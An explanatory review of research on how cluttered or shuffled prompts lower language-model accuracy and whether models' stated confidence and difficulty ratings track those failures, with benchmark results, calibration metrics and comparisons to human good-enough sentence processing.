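# Confident wrong answers from language models under load, and what they mean for self-reported difficulty

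## Load, difficulty and self-report in language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes a prompt and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Whether the reply is right depends on the problem and on what else the prompt contains. To get warning of errors, developers who build on these models often ask the model how hard a task is and how likely its answer is to be correct. Its self-report is useful only if it changes when the model becomes more likely to fail, and with long or cluttered prompts it often stays the same.

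*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) includes this word problem: Julia owns 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets 19 back and then loses 10. How many does she have now? A model that sees only this problem will usually find the answer, 241. But it may return a different number when the problem's lines are shuffled together with those of nine similar problems, even though each line is numbered by problem and the prompt still contains everything the answer requires. The model may give this wrong answer with the same fluent explanation and, if the user asks how sure it is, the same "95%".

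This case combines results from separate studies. Gupta and colleagues found that shuffling lines in this way reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1% across five small open models, but they did not ask the models how confident they were. The evidence on confidence comes from work such as *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which found that a model tends to rate the same partial solution more confidently when a long stretch of Shakespeare precedes the problem.

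### Load and its two kinds

*Load* means the demands that a prompt places on a model. The term comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller set out in 1988 in work on how people learn from solving problems. Researchers who study language models have adopted two of the theory's categories. *Intrinsic load* comes from the task itself, so a tart problem with eight transactions carries more of it than one with three. *Extraneous load* comes from how the task is presented. In Julia's tart problem, it could come from the nine other problems, the scrambled lines, the phrase "the first person mentioned" in place of her name, or an instruction to multiply 34 by 26 in the same reply.

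Load and difficulty are fairly easy to separate in a controlled experiment. The researcher holds the question and its answer fixed and changes only the rest of the prompt, so a change in accuracy has to come from presentation. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, applies a stricter rule to graduate economics problems, requiring that an added passage change neither the answer nor the worked solution. Load and difficulty are harder to separate in real documents. Gupta and colleagues also ran tests on scientific papers and legal contracts, but they left out scrambled order and vague references there because these are hard to introduce without making the task itself harder. If a contract says "the latter" and the reader has to work out which party that is, the extra inference is arguably part of the question.

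When applied to language models, "load" describes the input, and using the term does not show that the psychology behind it applies too. Sweller's theory explains human failures by the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, has no obvious counterpart to that store. Its attention mechanism can draw directly on the earlier tokens of the prompt each time it produces a new one. Nobody has shown that a transformer has an equivalent of human working memory, or that anything inside it corresponds to strain. Gupta and colleagues find that a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, differ in regular ways between the lighter and heavier versions of a problem. This shows that the network processes the two prompts differently, but not that either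 one strains it. The researchers suggest comparing models with people "without assuming shared underlying mechanisms", and leave the matched human study to future work.

### What people ask models to report

A *self-report* is anything a model states about its own state or performance when asked. It can come before or after the model attempts a problem. Akimitsu had each model rate every problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 in a fresh conversation, with an instruction not to solve it. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, once before the model had written any answer and once after. An early report can help avoid an attempt that would fail, while a later one can, at least in principle, take into account what went wrong during the attempt.

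Effort ratings are collected after the task and are modelled on a questionnaire for people. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* gives the wording of a 1986 scale on which people rate six aspects of a task they have just done, each on a line with 20 intervals. The mental-demand item covers whether the task was "easy or demanding, simple or complex", the effort item includes the words "How hard did you have to work", and the frustration item covers how irritated or stressed the person felt. When a model fills in the scale, an outsider can compare its mental-demand answer with how often it succeeds. The nearest available check on effort is the number of tokens the model wrote before answering, which measures length more than exertion, and there is no agreed check on frustration.

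Stated confidence is the self-report that researchers have studied most. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability between 0 and 1 for each answer option. Rodionov and colleagues offered ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range, and the model typically chose one of the top two. When they asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, it typically chose 98 or 99. Because the model typically used only the top two options, they report only how often it chose the highest.

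Models usually hedge without being asked, so phrases such as "probably" or "I may be wrong" count as self-reports only in a loose sense. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) studies a more formal signal, a dedicated marker that the model writes during its reasoning to flag uncertainty. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) instead uses a measure that requires no statement from the model, the entropy of its output, which is how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The paper finds that entropy rises with the number of distracting passages. A model's stated confidence may not fall when its entropy rises.

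Developers use all forms of self-report in much the same way. They set a threshold, and the system changes what it does when the report crosses it. It may pass the task to a stronger model or a person, decline to answer, ask the user for help, or fetch outside documents before trying. Michael and colleagues point to autonomous systems, which need a way to recognise when they are too uncertain to take an action. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *NOVA* that a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet generally cannot see its internal states, but can always read a confidence score in the reply. All of these schemes require the report to vary between tasks, because if a model gives every task a 3 out of 10, the threshold never triggers.

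### A test for difficulty reports

That dependence suggests a minimum requirement. Let $x$ be a task and $x'$ the same task under load. Write $p$ for the model's chance of answering correctly and $d$ for its difficulty rating. A useful rating satisfies

$$p(x') < p(x) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x') > d(x).$$

To pass the test, a model's reported difficulty must rise when load lowers its chance of success, and its stated confidence must fall. A report fails if accuracy drops while the report stays level or moves in the wrong direction.

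The test concerns probabilities, so a single failure like the one with Julia's tarts cannot settle it. A model that solves a clean problem nine times in ten will still sometimes miss it. Researchers therefore compare averages over many paired tasks, preferably with repeated runs. Akimitsu used 60 problems and 38 models, and ran each version five times. Adding an irrelevant passage cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, while rated difficulty dropped slightly. The drop in rated difficulty is small enough that it might be noise, but even an unchanged rating would fail the test.

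The "if" in the test also matters, because some load does no harm. Gupta and colleagues found that asking models to hold three words in reserve barely changed their arithmetic on the tart-style problems. A rating that rose with every added sentence would be no more useful than a word count, and would cost more. It would pass the test when extra text hurt performance, but raise false alarms when it didn't.

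Rating the tart problem 2 out of 10 in both prompts is defensible, since the arithmetic is equally easy each time and "how hard is this problem?" may well be a question about intrinsic load alone. But that rating doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the answer. For that, they need to know how likely the model is to succeed on this prompt as it stands, so the test scores the reply by that standard, whichever wording the user chose.

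### Calibration and discrimination

The test determines only a direction, so researchers measure two separate properties to judge how good a report is. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, four in five of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the report separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level.

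For $N$ answers, let $c_i$ be the stated confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. *Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

Too much confidence on some answers can cancel out too little on others in this average. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids the problem by sorting answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ according to stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averaging the size of the gap within each bin:

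$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ are the accuracy and the mean confidence in bin $m$. Zero is perfect.

The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the correct one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

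$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}) .$$

An AUROC of 1.0 means the scores perfectly separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it also works for difficulty ratings if the order is reversed. Calibration is harder to apply to difficulty ratings, because a rating of "7 out of 10" is not a probability.

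Suppose a model attempts ten clean tasks and ten loaded ones. It gets nine of the clean tasks and five of the loaded tasks right, and states 90% confidence in every answer. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. All the answers fall into one confidence bin, so the ECE is 0.20. The AUROC is 0.5 because the stated confidence is the same for correct and wrong answers.

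Subtracting 20 points from every stated confidence corrects the average but does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Mean confidence falls to 70%, which matches accuracy, and the ECE drops to zero. The scores still tie, and AUROC does not change because subtracting a constant leaves their order alone. Confidence is now 20 points too low on the clean tasks and 20 points too high on the loaded ones, and these errors cancel only because the set contains equal numbers of each. If next week's tasks are all loaded, the overconfidence will return. Overconfidence also tends to grow as tasks get harder, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect, so a fixed correction may fail when difficulty changes.

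Two other ways of stating confidence on the same twenty answers show what a better report could look like.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Passes the load test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all twenty | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| 70% on all twenty | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 90% on clean tasks, 50% on loaded | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 95% on correct answers, 85% on wrong | 22 points | 0.29 | 1.00 | Yes |

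A model that states 90% on clean tasks and 50% on loaded ones is perfectly calibrated and passes the test. A rule that sends anything below 80% to a person would catch five of the six errors, but would also refer five correct answers. Within the loaded group, the model's self-report doesn't distinguish the five wrong answers from the five right ones. The model in the last row has the worst calibration of the four but is the most useful for catching mistakes, since a cut-off at 90% finds all six errors and refers nothing else. Someone would first have to learn from past results that 90% is the right cut-off.

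Published measurements often look more like the top of the table than the bottom. Michael and colleagues found that eleven models of the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generation averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of 9 points. In the *NOVA* experiments of Liu and colleagues, four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from retrieved passages, with average ECE between 0.41 and 0.58 and AUROC between 0.55 and 0.68. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a pattern much like the twenty-task example, with high confidence scores on correct and incorrect answers alike. A model can still contain information that separates correct from incorrect answers better than its stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which stated confidence was near chance, while probes, small classifiers that read a model's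 internal activations, reached AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items.

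## Which kinds of load make models answer wrongly

Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps each target problem fixed and varies five aspects of its presentation: the number of other problems around it, how closely they resemble it, a second task to do alongside it, the order of the lines, and whether the prompt states everything explicitly or leaves something to infer.

The problems come in three families. The maths problems are word problems like the one about Julia's tarts. In the contextual family, the model follows a five-step chain of invented names (Lutu becomes Nogu, Nogu becomes Yomubu, and so on) and has to give the name that the chain began with. In the analogy family, the model sees pairs of related words with letter codes attached, such as "ho" for Nevada and "!ho" for Las Vegas, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new pair. Each family has 200 target problems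 per axis. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered them: three sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used open models so that they could also train a detector of extraneous load on the models' activations.

### Scrambled lines and missing names

The two columns below show a low-load and a high-load prompt in the benchmark's format. Each is shortened to two problems, while a real prompt on this axis has ten. Both end by asking how many tarts Julia has now.

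| Ordered | Shuffled across problems |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Julia has 276 tarts. | 2.3 Gavin gives away 13 marbles. |
| 1.2 Julia hands out 4 sets of 11 tarts. | 1.4 Julia loses 10 tarts. |
| 1.3 Julia gets 19 tarts back. | 2.1 Gavin has 160 marbles. |
| 1.4 Julia loses 10 tarts. | 1.2 Julia hands out 4 sets of 11 tarts. |
| 2.1 Gavin has 160 marbles. | 2.4 Gavin finds 25 marbles. |
| 2.2 Gavin wins 74 marbles. | 1.1 Julia has 276 tarts. |
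| 2.3 Gavin gives away 13 marbles. | 2.2 Gavin wins 74 marbles. |
| 2.4 Gavin finds 25 marbles. | 1.3 Julia gets 19 tarts back. |

Both columns contain the same lines, and the order of Julia's lines doesn't affect her answer, because they are all additions and subtractions. The model only has to collect her four lines, yet this reordering lowered average maths accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled lines only within each problem, so that Julia's four stayed together, accuracy fell only to 76.3%. Most of the drop therefore comes from having to pick out the target's lines from the others.

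Contextual reasoning held up better, at 95.4% after shuffling within chains and 83.7% after shuffling across them. One likely reason is that each invented name links a line to its neighbour, so a line that ends in "Yomubu" leads to the line that begins with it. Replacing a single name in the chain with "the latter" did far more harm, lowering accuracy from 91.3% to 54.4%. All five models did worse, Qwen3-4B by 44 points and Qwen3-14B by 23.5. In maths, replacing a name with "the first person mentioned" lowered accuracy by only 7.9 points.

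This axis may not measure presentation alone. Working out what "the latter" refers to takes a reasoning step that the plain version doesn't need. In the analogy family, the underspecified prompt removes evidence by hiding all but one of the example outputs. Scrambled lines are a cleaner case because they neither add to the problem nor remove anything from it.

For comparison, the researchers also made some of the maths problems themselves harder, for instance by writing "7 boxes of 9 stickers" where the easy version had 63. This lowered scores by 16.9 points, about half the drop caused by shuffling lines across problems.

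### Material that competes with the target

The averages for all five axes show how uneven the effects are. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent before and after the change.

| Change to the prompt | Maths | Contextual | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 problem to 50 (20 for analogy) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Similar distractors in place of dissimilar ones | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
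| Second task: remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5 | 97.2 → 95.9 | 45.0 → 38.5 |
| Second task: count a word | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Second task: multiply two numbers | 88.3 → 85.1 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 45.0 → 38.6 |
| Lines shuffled within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| Lines shuffled across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| One element left to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

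Distractors lower accuracy most when they supply another plausible answer. In maths, a similar distractor shares the target's topic but uses different operations. One published example has a target about Julia's scones and a distractor about her cookies. Similar maths distractors lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. In the contextual family, similar distractors raised accuracy by 4 points. Questions in that family mention something that occurs in only one chain, so a similar chain doesn't supply another plausible answer.

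The analogy results deserve the least weight, although they look worst. The prompt lists three possible rules, so a model that picked one at random would be right about a third of the time. The models averaged 21.0% with similar distractors and 18.5% with lines shuffled across problems. These below-chance scores suggest that the other examples pulled the models towards a wrong rule. However, the published template includes the instruction to continue "using the same pattern" without specifying which examples it means. When four of the five example sets share the target's subject and follow other rules, the prompt may not determine a single answer.

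Adding a second task did less damage. Counting how often "the" appears in the prompt lowered maths scores by 6.1 points, and multiplying 34 by 26 lowered them by 3.2. Remembering the words TIGER, RED and JULY left the maths average almost unchanged, but only because Llama 3.1 8B rose from 58.5% to 73.0%, for no obvious reason, while the other four models lost between 1 and 6 points each. Small losses make sense for a transformer because the three words stay in the prompt and the model can copy them out at the end, so the task requires little memory.

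### Length on its own

CogLoadBench shows that prompt length alone is not the main cause of wrong answers. Going from one maths problem to fifty lowered accuracy by 14.0 points, while shuffling ten problems without adding a word lowered it by 34.4. With twenty problems in the prompt, maths accuracy was still 86.8%, only 2.5 points below the figure for a single problem, so most of the loss from extra problems came between twenty and fifty. In the contextual family, the models did better with five chains than with one, mostly because Llama 3.1 8B improved by 13.5 points.

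Gupta and colleagues also tested whether prompt length distinguishes high-load prompts from low-load ones. For shuffled prompts the AUROC was 0.500, which is chance, because both versions contain the same words. A warning system based on token count would therefore miss shuffling, the most damaging change to the maths problems.

Added text lowered scores more in real documents. In a test on legal contracts, the model had to extract the passage that answered a reviewer's question. Replies were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct passage on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 68.5 when it saw only the relevant chunk of contract and 40.8 when 49 random chunks from other contracts were added. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 78.0 to 53.6. Each added chunk makes the input longer and is also another possible source for the answer. When the added chunks resembled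 the target, the scores dropped further, to 29.1 and 40.5, with the total still at 50 chunks. Part of the loss with random chunks may come from the test itself. The researchers describe screening out rival answers only for the similar chunks, so some of the random ones may contain a clause that also fits the question.

### When extra length means extra work

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark with a similar name, seems to contradict this. It tested 22 reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, and varied length, intrinsic difficulty and distractors separately. Length hurt performance the most.

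Each CogniLoad puzzle introduces a few people with attributes such as sock colour or the music they last heard. A list of statements then changes those attributes, for example "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." At the end, the model has to give one attribute of one person. The lists run from 20 to 250 statements. A difficulty setting $d$, from 1 to 10, controls the number of people and attributes and how many conditions and changes one statement can contain. The last setting is the share of statements that affect the person the final question is about, from 5% to 95%, with the rest acting as distractors.

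Length in these puzzles is different from length in CogLoadBench, because every extra statement adds a step. Even a solver that tracked only the person in question would have to check each statement to see whether it applied. In a follow-up that tests 25 models, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count the work as

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{N} k_t + \sum_{t \in R} m_t ,$$

where $N$ is the number of statements, $k_t$ is the number of conditions in statement $t$, $m_t$ is the number of changes it makes, and $R$ is the set of statements that affect the person in question. At difficulty 5, a statement has three conditions and three changes on average. If half the statements are relevant, a list of 20 takes about 90 operations and a list of 250 takes about 1,125. CogniLoad's length is therefore largely intrinsic load, and its results don't conflict with the finding that extra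 text alone does limited harm.

The table shows accuracy in per cent by number of statements, which distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The last column gives the share of errors at 250 statements in which the reply reached the token limit.

| Model | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | Errors from the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 76 | 38% |
| o3 | 99 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 21% |
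| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 82 | 21 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89 | 66 | 48 | 27 | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 55 | 38 | 26 | under 1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 0% |

As puzzles grew from 20 to 100 statements, GPT-5 lost 4 points and Qwen3-32B lost 44. At 250, only GPT-5 and o3 (an earlier OpenAI model) were right more than half the time. Random guessing would succeed about 19% of the time on average, because a puzzle of difficulty $d$ has $d+1$ possible values for each attribute (three when $d$ is 1). Qwen3-1.7B was at that level from 50 statements onwards, so adding more could hardly lower its score. Qwen3-32B ended up not far above chance.

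To compare models on one scale, Kaiser and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1 d + b_2 \log_{10} N + b_3 s + b_4 s^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of a correct answer, $s$ is the share of relevant statements, and the $b$ terms measure how sensitive the model is to each setting. The squared term lets accuracy dip in the middle of the range of $s$. With the other settings at their averages, predicted accuracy is 50% when $N$ is about 54 statements for Qwen3-32B, 70 for the DeepSeek model and 383 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is an extrapolation, since no puzzle had more than 250 statements.

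Intrinsic difficulty also lowered accuracy in every model. Raising $d$ from 1 to 10 took GPT-5 from 100% to 82% and Qwen3-32B from 76% to 28%. Distractors had a smaller, less regular effect. Most models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements were relevant, and better with either more or fewer distractors. GPT-5 fell from 97% to 89%, then rose to 91%.

This curve measures more than distraction, because the number of statements stays fixed and fewer distractors means more changes to apply. By the formula above, going from 5% relevant statements to 95% in a 250-statement puzzle of difficulty 5 raises the work from about 790 operations to about 1,460. As the share of relevant statements rises, the problem shifts from finding the few that matter to keeping up with many changes. Kaiser and colleagues suggest this kind of trade-off in their follow-up.

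Some errors are also easier to recognise than others, which matters when deciding whether to trust a reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy collapsed at 250 statements mostly because the experiment limited the prompt and reply together to about 32,000 tokens. In the follow-up, which pools puzzles of all lengths, it finished 77% of its replies within the limit and got 97% of those right. A reply that stops partway through its reasoning is easy to recognise as a failure. Qwen3-32B, however, hit the limit in only one of its 2,590 errors at the longest setting. About 98% of those errors were answers in the expected format that gave the wrong colour, place or other value, so a reader couldn't tell from the format that they were wrong.

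The models also did not usually fail by stopping early. Among finished replies in the follow-up, incorrect ones were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones. But that average mixes easy and hard puzzles, so it is compatible with the separate finding that irrelevant context can shorten a model's reasoning on the same problem.

### Irrelevant passages and neutral padding

*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) controls for length more directly. Its benchmark, Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation (ICE), has 200 questions that require a model to combine facts from several passages. Some prompts mix irrelevant passages with relevant ones, and others put all the irrelevant passages first. A control condition pads the prompt to the same length with neutral text, such as sentences from old literature. If length alone caused the errors, the padding would cause as many as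 the irrelevant passages.

Results from three of the five models can't show whether load lowers accuracy, because those models scored 0% in every condition, including prompts with no added text. Adapala's abstract mentions only two of them, the small models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but the full results show the same for Llama 3 70B. Adapala attributes the zeros to the difficulty of the questions. That explanation fits poorly with the design, which includes two-step questions so that every model has a reasonable starting score. When a 70-billion-parameter model gets none of 200 questions right, the cause is at least as likely to be a fault in the answer format or the exact-match scoring.

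GPT-4o's results are hard to interpret for another reason. About 32% of its replies left out the final answer. Changing the prompts and scoring reduced the unusable share to 12%, but missing answers could still distort its scores. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 55% at the heaviest load, but the trend was not statistically significant.

That leaves Gemini 2.0 Flash. It answered 85% of questions correctly with no irrelevant text, 82% when the load was 20%, 78% at 50% and 72% at 80%. Adapala reports a slope of −0.003 per percentage point of load. A slope that steep would cost 24 points of accuracy over the full range and leave the model at 61%. The published averages imply something gentler:

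$$\frac{0.72 - 0.85}{80} \approx -0.0016 .$$

So ten more points of irrelevant text cost this model about 1.6 points of accuracy, roughly half of what the reported slope implies.

Gemini scored 82% with neutral padding, which supports the view that length alone did little harm, but the comparison isn't clean. The padding came from old novels, which are as irrelevant to a question about company filings as a passage from an unrelated document. The passage may do more harm because it can be mistaken for evidence, like the similar distractors in CogLoadBench. Adapala also reports a single padding score, not one for each length, so it isn't clear whether to compare it with the 72% or with a milder condition. ICE has only one usable model, so it only weakly supports a conclusion that rests mainly on CogLoadBench.

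### How far better models escape

None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026. Even in the February 2026 follow-up to CogniLoad, the newest models are GPT-5 and others from 2025. Better models have come out since, and their drops may be smaller than those reported here.

Comparisons between the older models suggest that some effects shrink faster than others as models improve. In CogLoadBench, shuffling contextual chains together lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 27.5 points and Qwen3-14B's by only 3. Shuffling maths problems together lowered their scores by 38.5 and 33 points, so the larger model had hardly any advantage. In CogniLoad, length barely affected GPT-5 up to 100 statements, but on the contracts its F1 fell by about 28 points when 49 random chunks were added to the relevant one. The F1 of Qwen3-14B, a far smaller model, fell by 29 points. Strength on long logic puzzles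 evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find the right passage among many plausible ones, so anyone using a newer model would need to test the two abilities separately.

### Errors without a confidence score

All of these benchmarks score only whether the answer was right. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that future versions of CogniLoad could measure the uncertainty of solutions. Adapala states that ICE counts incorrect answers, not "confident misstatements". In *What affects a chatbot's ability to solve logical problems?*, a promotional article about CogniLoad from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Kaiser says that even the best chatbots can "sound confident and fluent" and still be wrong. That may well be true, but the CogniLoad experiments didn't record how confident any model was.

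The results therefore show that load causes errors, but not whether a model's self-report would warn of them. The current benchmarks give the same score to a model that gets the shuffled tart problem wrong at 95% confidence as to one that gets it wrong at 40%. To test self-report, someone would have to run the same paired prompts again and ask for a rating each time, as Akimitsu did with economics problems.

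## Evidence that models under load turn to heuristics

When load keeps a model from carrying out the full procedure, the model usually still writes an answer, but an accuracy score doesn't show how the model reached it. On the shuffled tart problem, a model might give a different wrong number on every run, stop partway, or take a shortcut that leads to the same wrong number each time. Asking again reveals the error only if the answer changes.

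### What the wrong answers would look like

*Random error* scatters. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured it by sampling at least 30 answers per question and splitting the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} .$$

A model's errors can be split into bias, which comes from leaning towards one wrong answer, and variance, which comes from switching between answers. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the share of error due to variance grew as models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini reasoned for longer or took more actions. That share was also larger in longer attempts at a given question than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance but did not change the bias. However, reasoning length is only a rough stand-in for load, because the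 experiments did not vary how demanding the prompts were.

In a *breakdown*, the model gives no usable answer. On the longest CogniLoad puzzles, Kaiser and colleagues counted 605 replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that fitted none of their main error types. Many of these replies stated that the puzzle was unsolvable. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on stories about what characters believe. On the most complex of its three benchmarks, errors clustered in extremely long replies.

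A *shift to a heuristic* predicts something more specific. Load should do little harm where the shortcut happens to give the right answer, and a lot where it gives the wrong one. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions about plausible and implausible sentences, with accuracy $a_P$ and $a_I$ when there is no load. If load makes it guess on a share $g$ of the questions, the gap between the two becomes

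$$(1-g)(a_P - a_I),$$

which is smaller than before. If load instead makes it choose the plausible answer on a share $h$, it gets those questions right for plausible sentences and wrong for implausible ones, and the gap becomes

$$(1-h)(a_P - a_I) + h .$$

A hypothetical model scores 98% on two-choice questions where the more plausible answer is correct and 92% where it is wrong. If it guessed on a fifth of each set, its scores would fall to 88.4% and 83.6%, a gap of 4.8 points. If it chose the more plausible answer on that fifth instead, its scores would be 98.4% and 73.6%, a gap of 24.8 points.

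If the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences widens under load, the model may be turning to a heuristic. But implausible sentences may also be harder, and load may hurt performance more on hard items. The evidence is stronger if the errors also fall on the particular sentences where the heuristic would mislead.

### Good-enough reading in people

Psychologists proposed this kind of shortcut for human readers long before anyone tested it on language models. In 2002, Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues argued that people often analyse a sentence only as far as the task requires, which they called "good-enough processing". *Good-enough processing, home language proficiency, cognitive skills, and task effects* describes it as two parallel routes, a slow but precise one that works through the grammar and a quick but sometimes wrong one that uses experience.

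When people hear a passive sentence such as "The dog was bitten by the man", they often take the dog to be the biter. That reading fits two rules of thumb, that the first noun in an English sentence usually names the actor and that dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) reviews an experiment by Ferreira that tested whether such sentences are hard only because they are rare. Listeners understood another rare construction just as well as ordinary active sentences, as long as its first noun was the actor.

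The link with load is less settled. In *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem*, older adults followed the literal grammar of implausible sentences less often than younger adults did, which the researchers interpreted as a way to save working memory. But Frances found 21 studies that tested the theory directly in healthy adults, and calls their evidence mixed. One of those studies used the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which readers tend to take to mean that every head injury should be treated seriously, although its grammar implies the opposite. Working-memory capacity made no difference to how often people misread it, and the experimenters suggested that the cause was a loss of motivation rather than a lack of memory.

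### Sentences mixed with sums

Adding a second task can reduce a model's accuracy, and *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found losses even from adding formatting instructions. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) studied the kinds of mistakes a second task causes. They used plausible and implausible versions of sentences, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail" and "The cocktail blended the bartender". They placed each sentence alongside two unrelated clauses and asked a yes/no question about who did what.

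The second task is addition, and its numbers and symbols alternate with the words of the sentence. One item begins "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633". The model has to recover the sum 5 + 6, report 11 as the value of x5633, do the same for the sums that follow, and then answer the question about the sentence. Each sum has two or three numbers, each 1 to 30 digits long.

A drop in accuracy could come from the clutter and not from the work, so the study has three conditions. The *single task* gives the sentence alone. The *noisy single task* gives the same jumble of words and numbers as the dual task, but tells the model to ignore the numbers. Only the *dual task* requires it to solve them. If clutter alone causes the misreadings, they should be as common in the noisy condition as in the dual one. For each item, the researchers compared the gap between plausible and implausible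 accuracy:

$$D = (\text{plausible} - \text{implausible})_{\text{dual}} - (\text{plausible} - \text{implausible})_{\text{noisy}} .$$

A positive $D$ means that solving the sums widened the gap more than their presence alone did. The researchers made the same comparison with the single task.

The study tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sentence constructions. It kept only trials in which the model had solved the sums correctly, so a model could not score well on the sentences by skipping the arithmetic. GPT-4o solved 99% of the sums with two one-digit numbers, 77% of those with two 30-digit numbers, and only 4% of those with three 30-digit numbers, so its results exclude the last type.

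| Models | What happened to implausible sentences |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accuracy lower in the dual task than in the other two conditions, in four of six constructions |
| o3-mini, o4-mini | Similar pattern in four of six constructions, but accuracy near 100% throughout |
| GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3, Gemma-3 | Accuracy already lower in the noisy task, with generally no significant further change in the dual task |

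GPT-4o is therefore the clearest case of the second task causing a shift. The effect in o3-mini and o4-mini is statistically detectable but must be small, because they gave so few wrong answers.

The control uses the same input text, but the dual task adds more than arithmetic. Its prompt also includes an instruction to "prioritize the quality of solving the math problems over answering the sentence", and the model writes out every sum before it answers the question, which puts extra text between the sentence and the answer. Either difference could make the model read less carefully. Having the model copy out the sums unsolved, with the same instruction about priorities, would separate these effects from the arithmetic.

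Emura and Sugawara also gave the task to people, using only one-digit sums. After screening, 14 of the 33 participants remained, too few for statistical tests.

| Condition | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 95% | 92% | 2.5 points |
| Noisy single | 88% | 84% | 3.5 points |
| Dual | 82% | 75% | 6.4 points |

The gap widened, but accuracy on plausible sentences also fell by 13 points, which a plausibility shortcut can't explain. In the simple model above, the human figures fit if people guessed on about 30% of dual-task questions and went by plausibility on about 5%. The calculation is rough, but it shows that a real shift to a heuristic can account for a small part of the errors under load.

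### A sentence where the plausible reading is wrong

One item in the study is "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", followed by the question "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" The words "was" and "by" make the sentence passive, so the noun after "by" names what did the blending. In this absurd scenario, the cocktail blended the bartender, so the correct answer is no.

"Was" and "by" are function words, which carry grammar more than content. Without them, the sentence reduces to *bartender, blend, cocktail*. These words follow the usual English order of actor, action and object, and they describe what bartenders do. A model that relied on the content words and general knowledge would answer yes.

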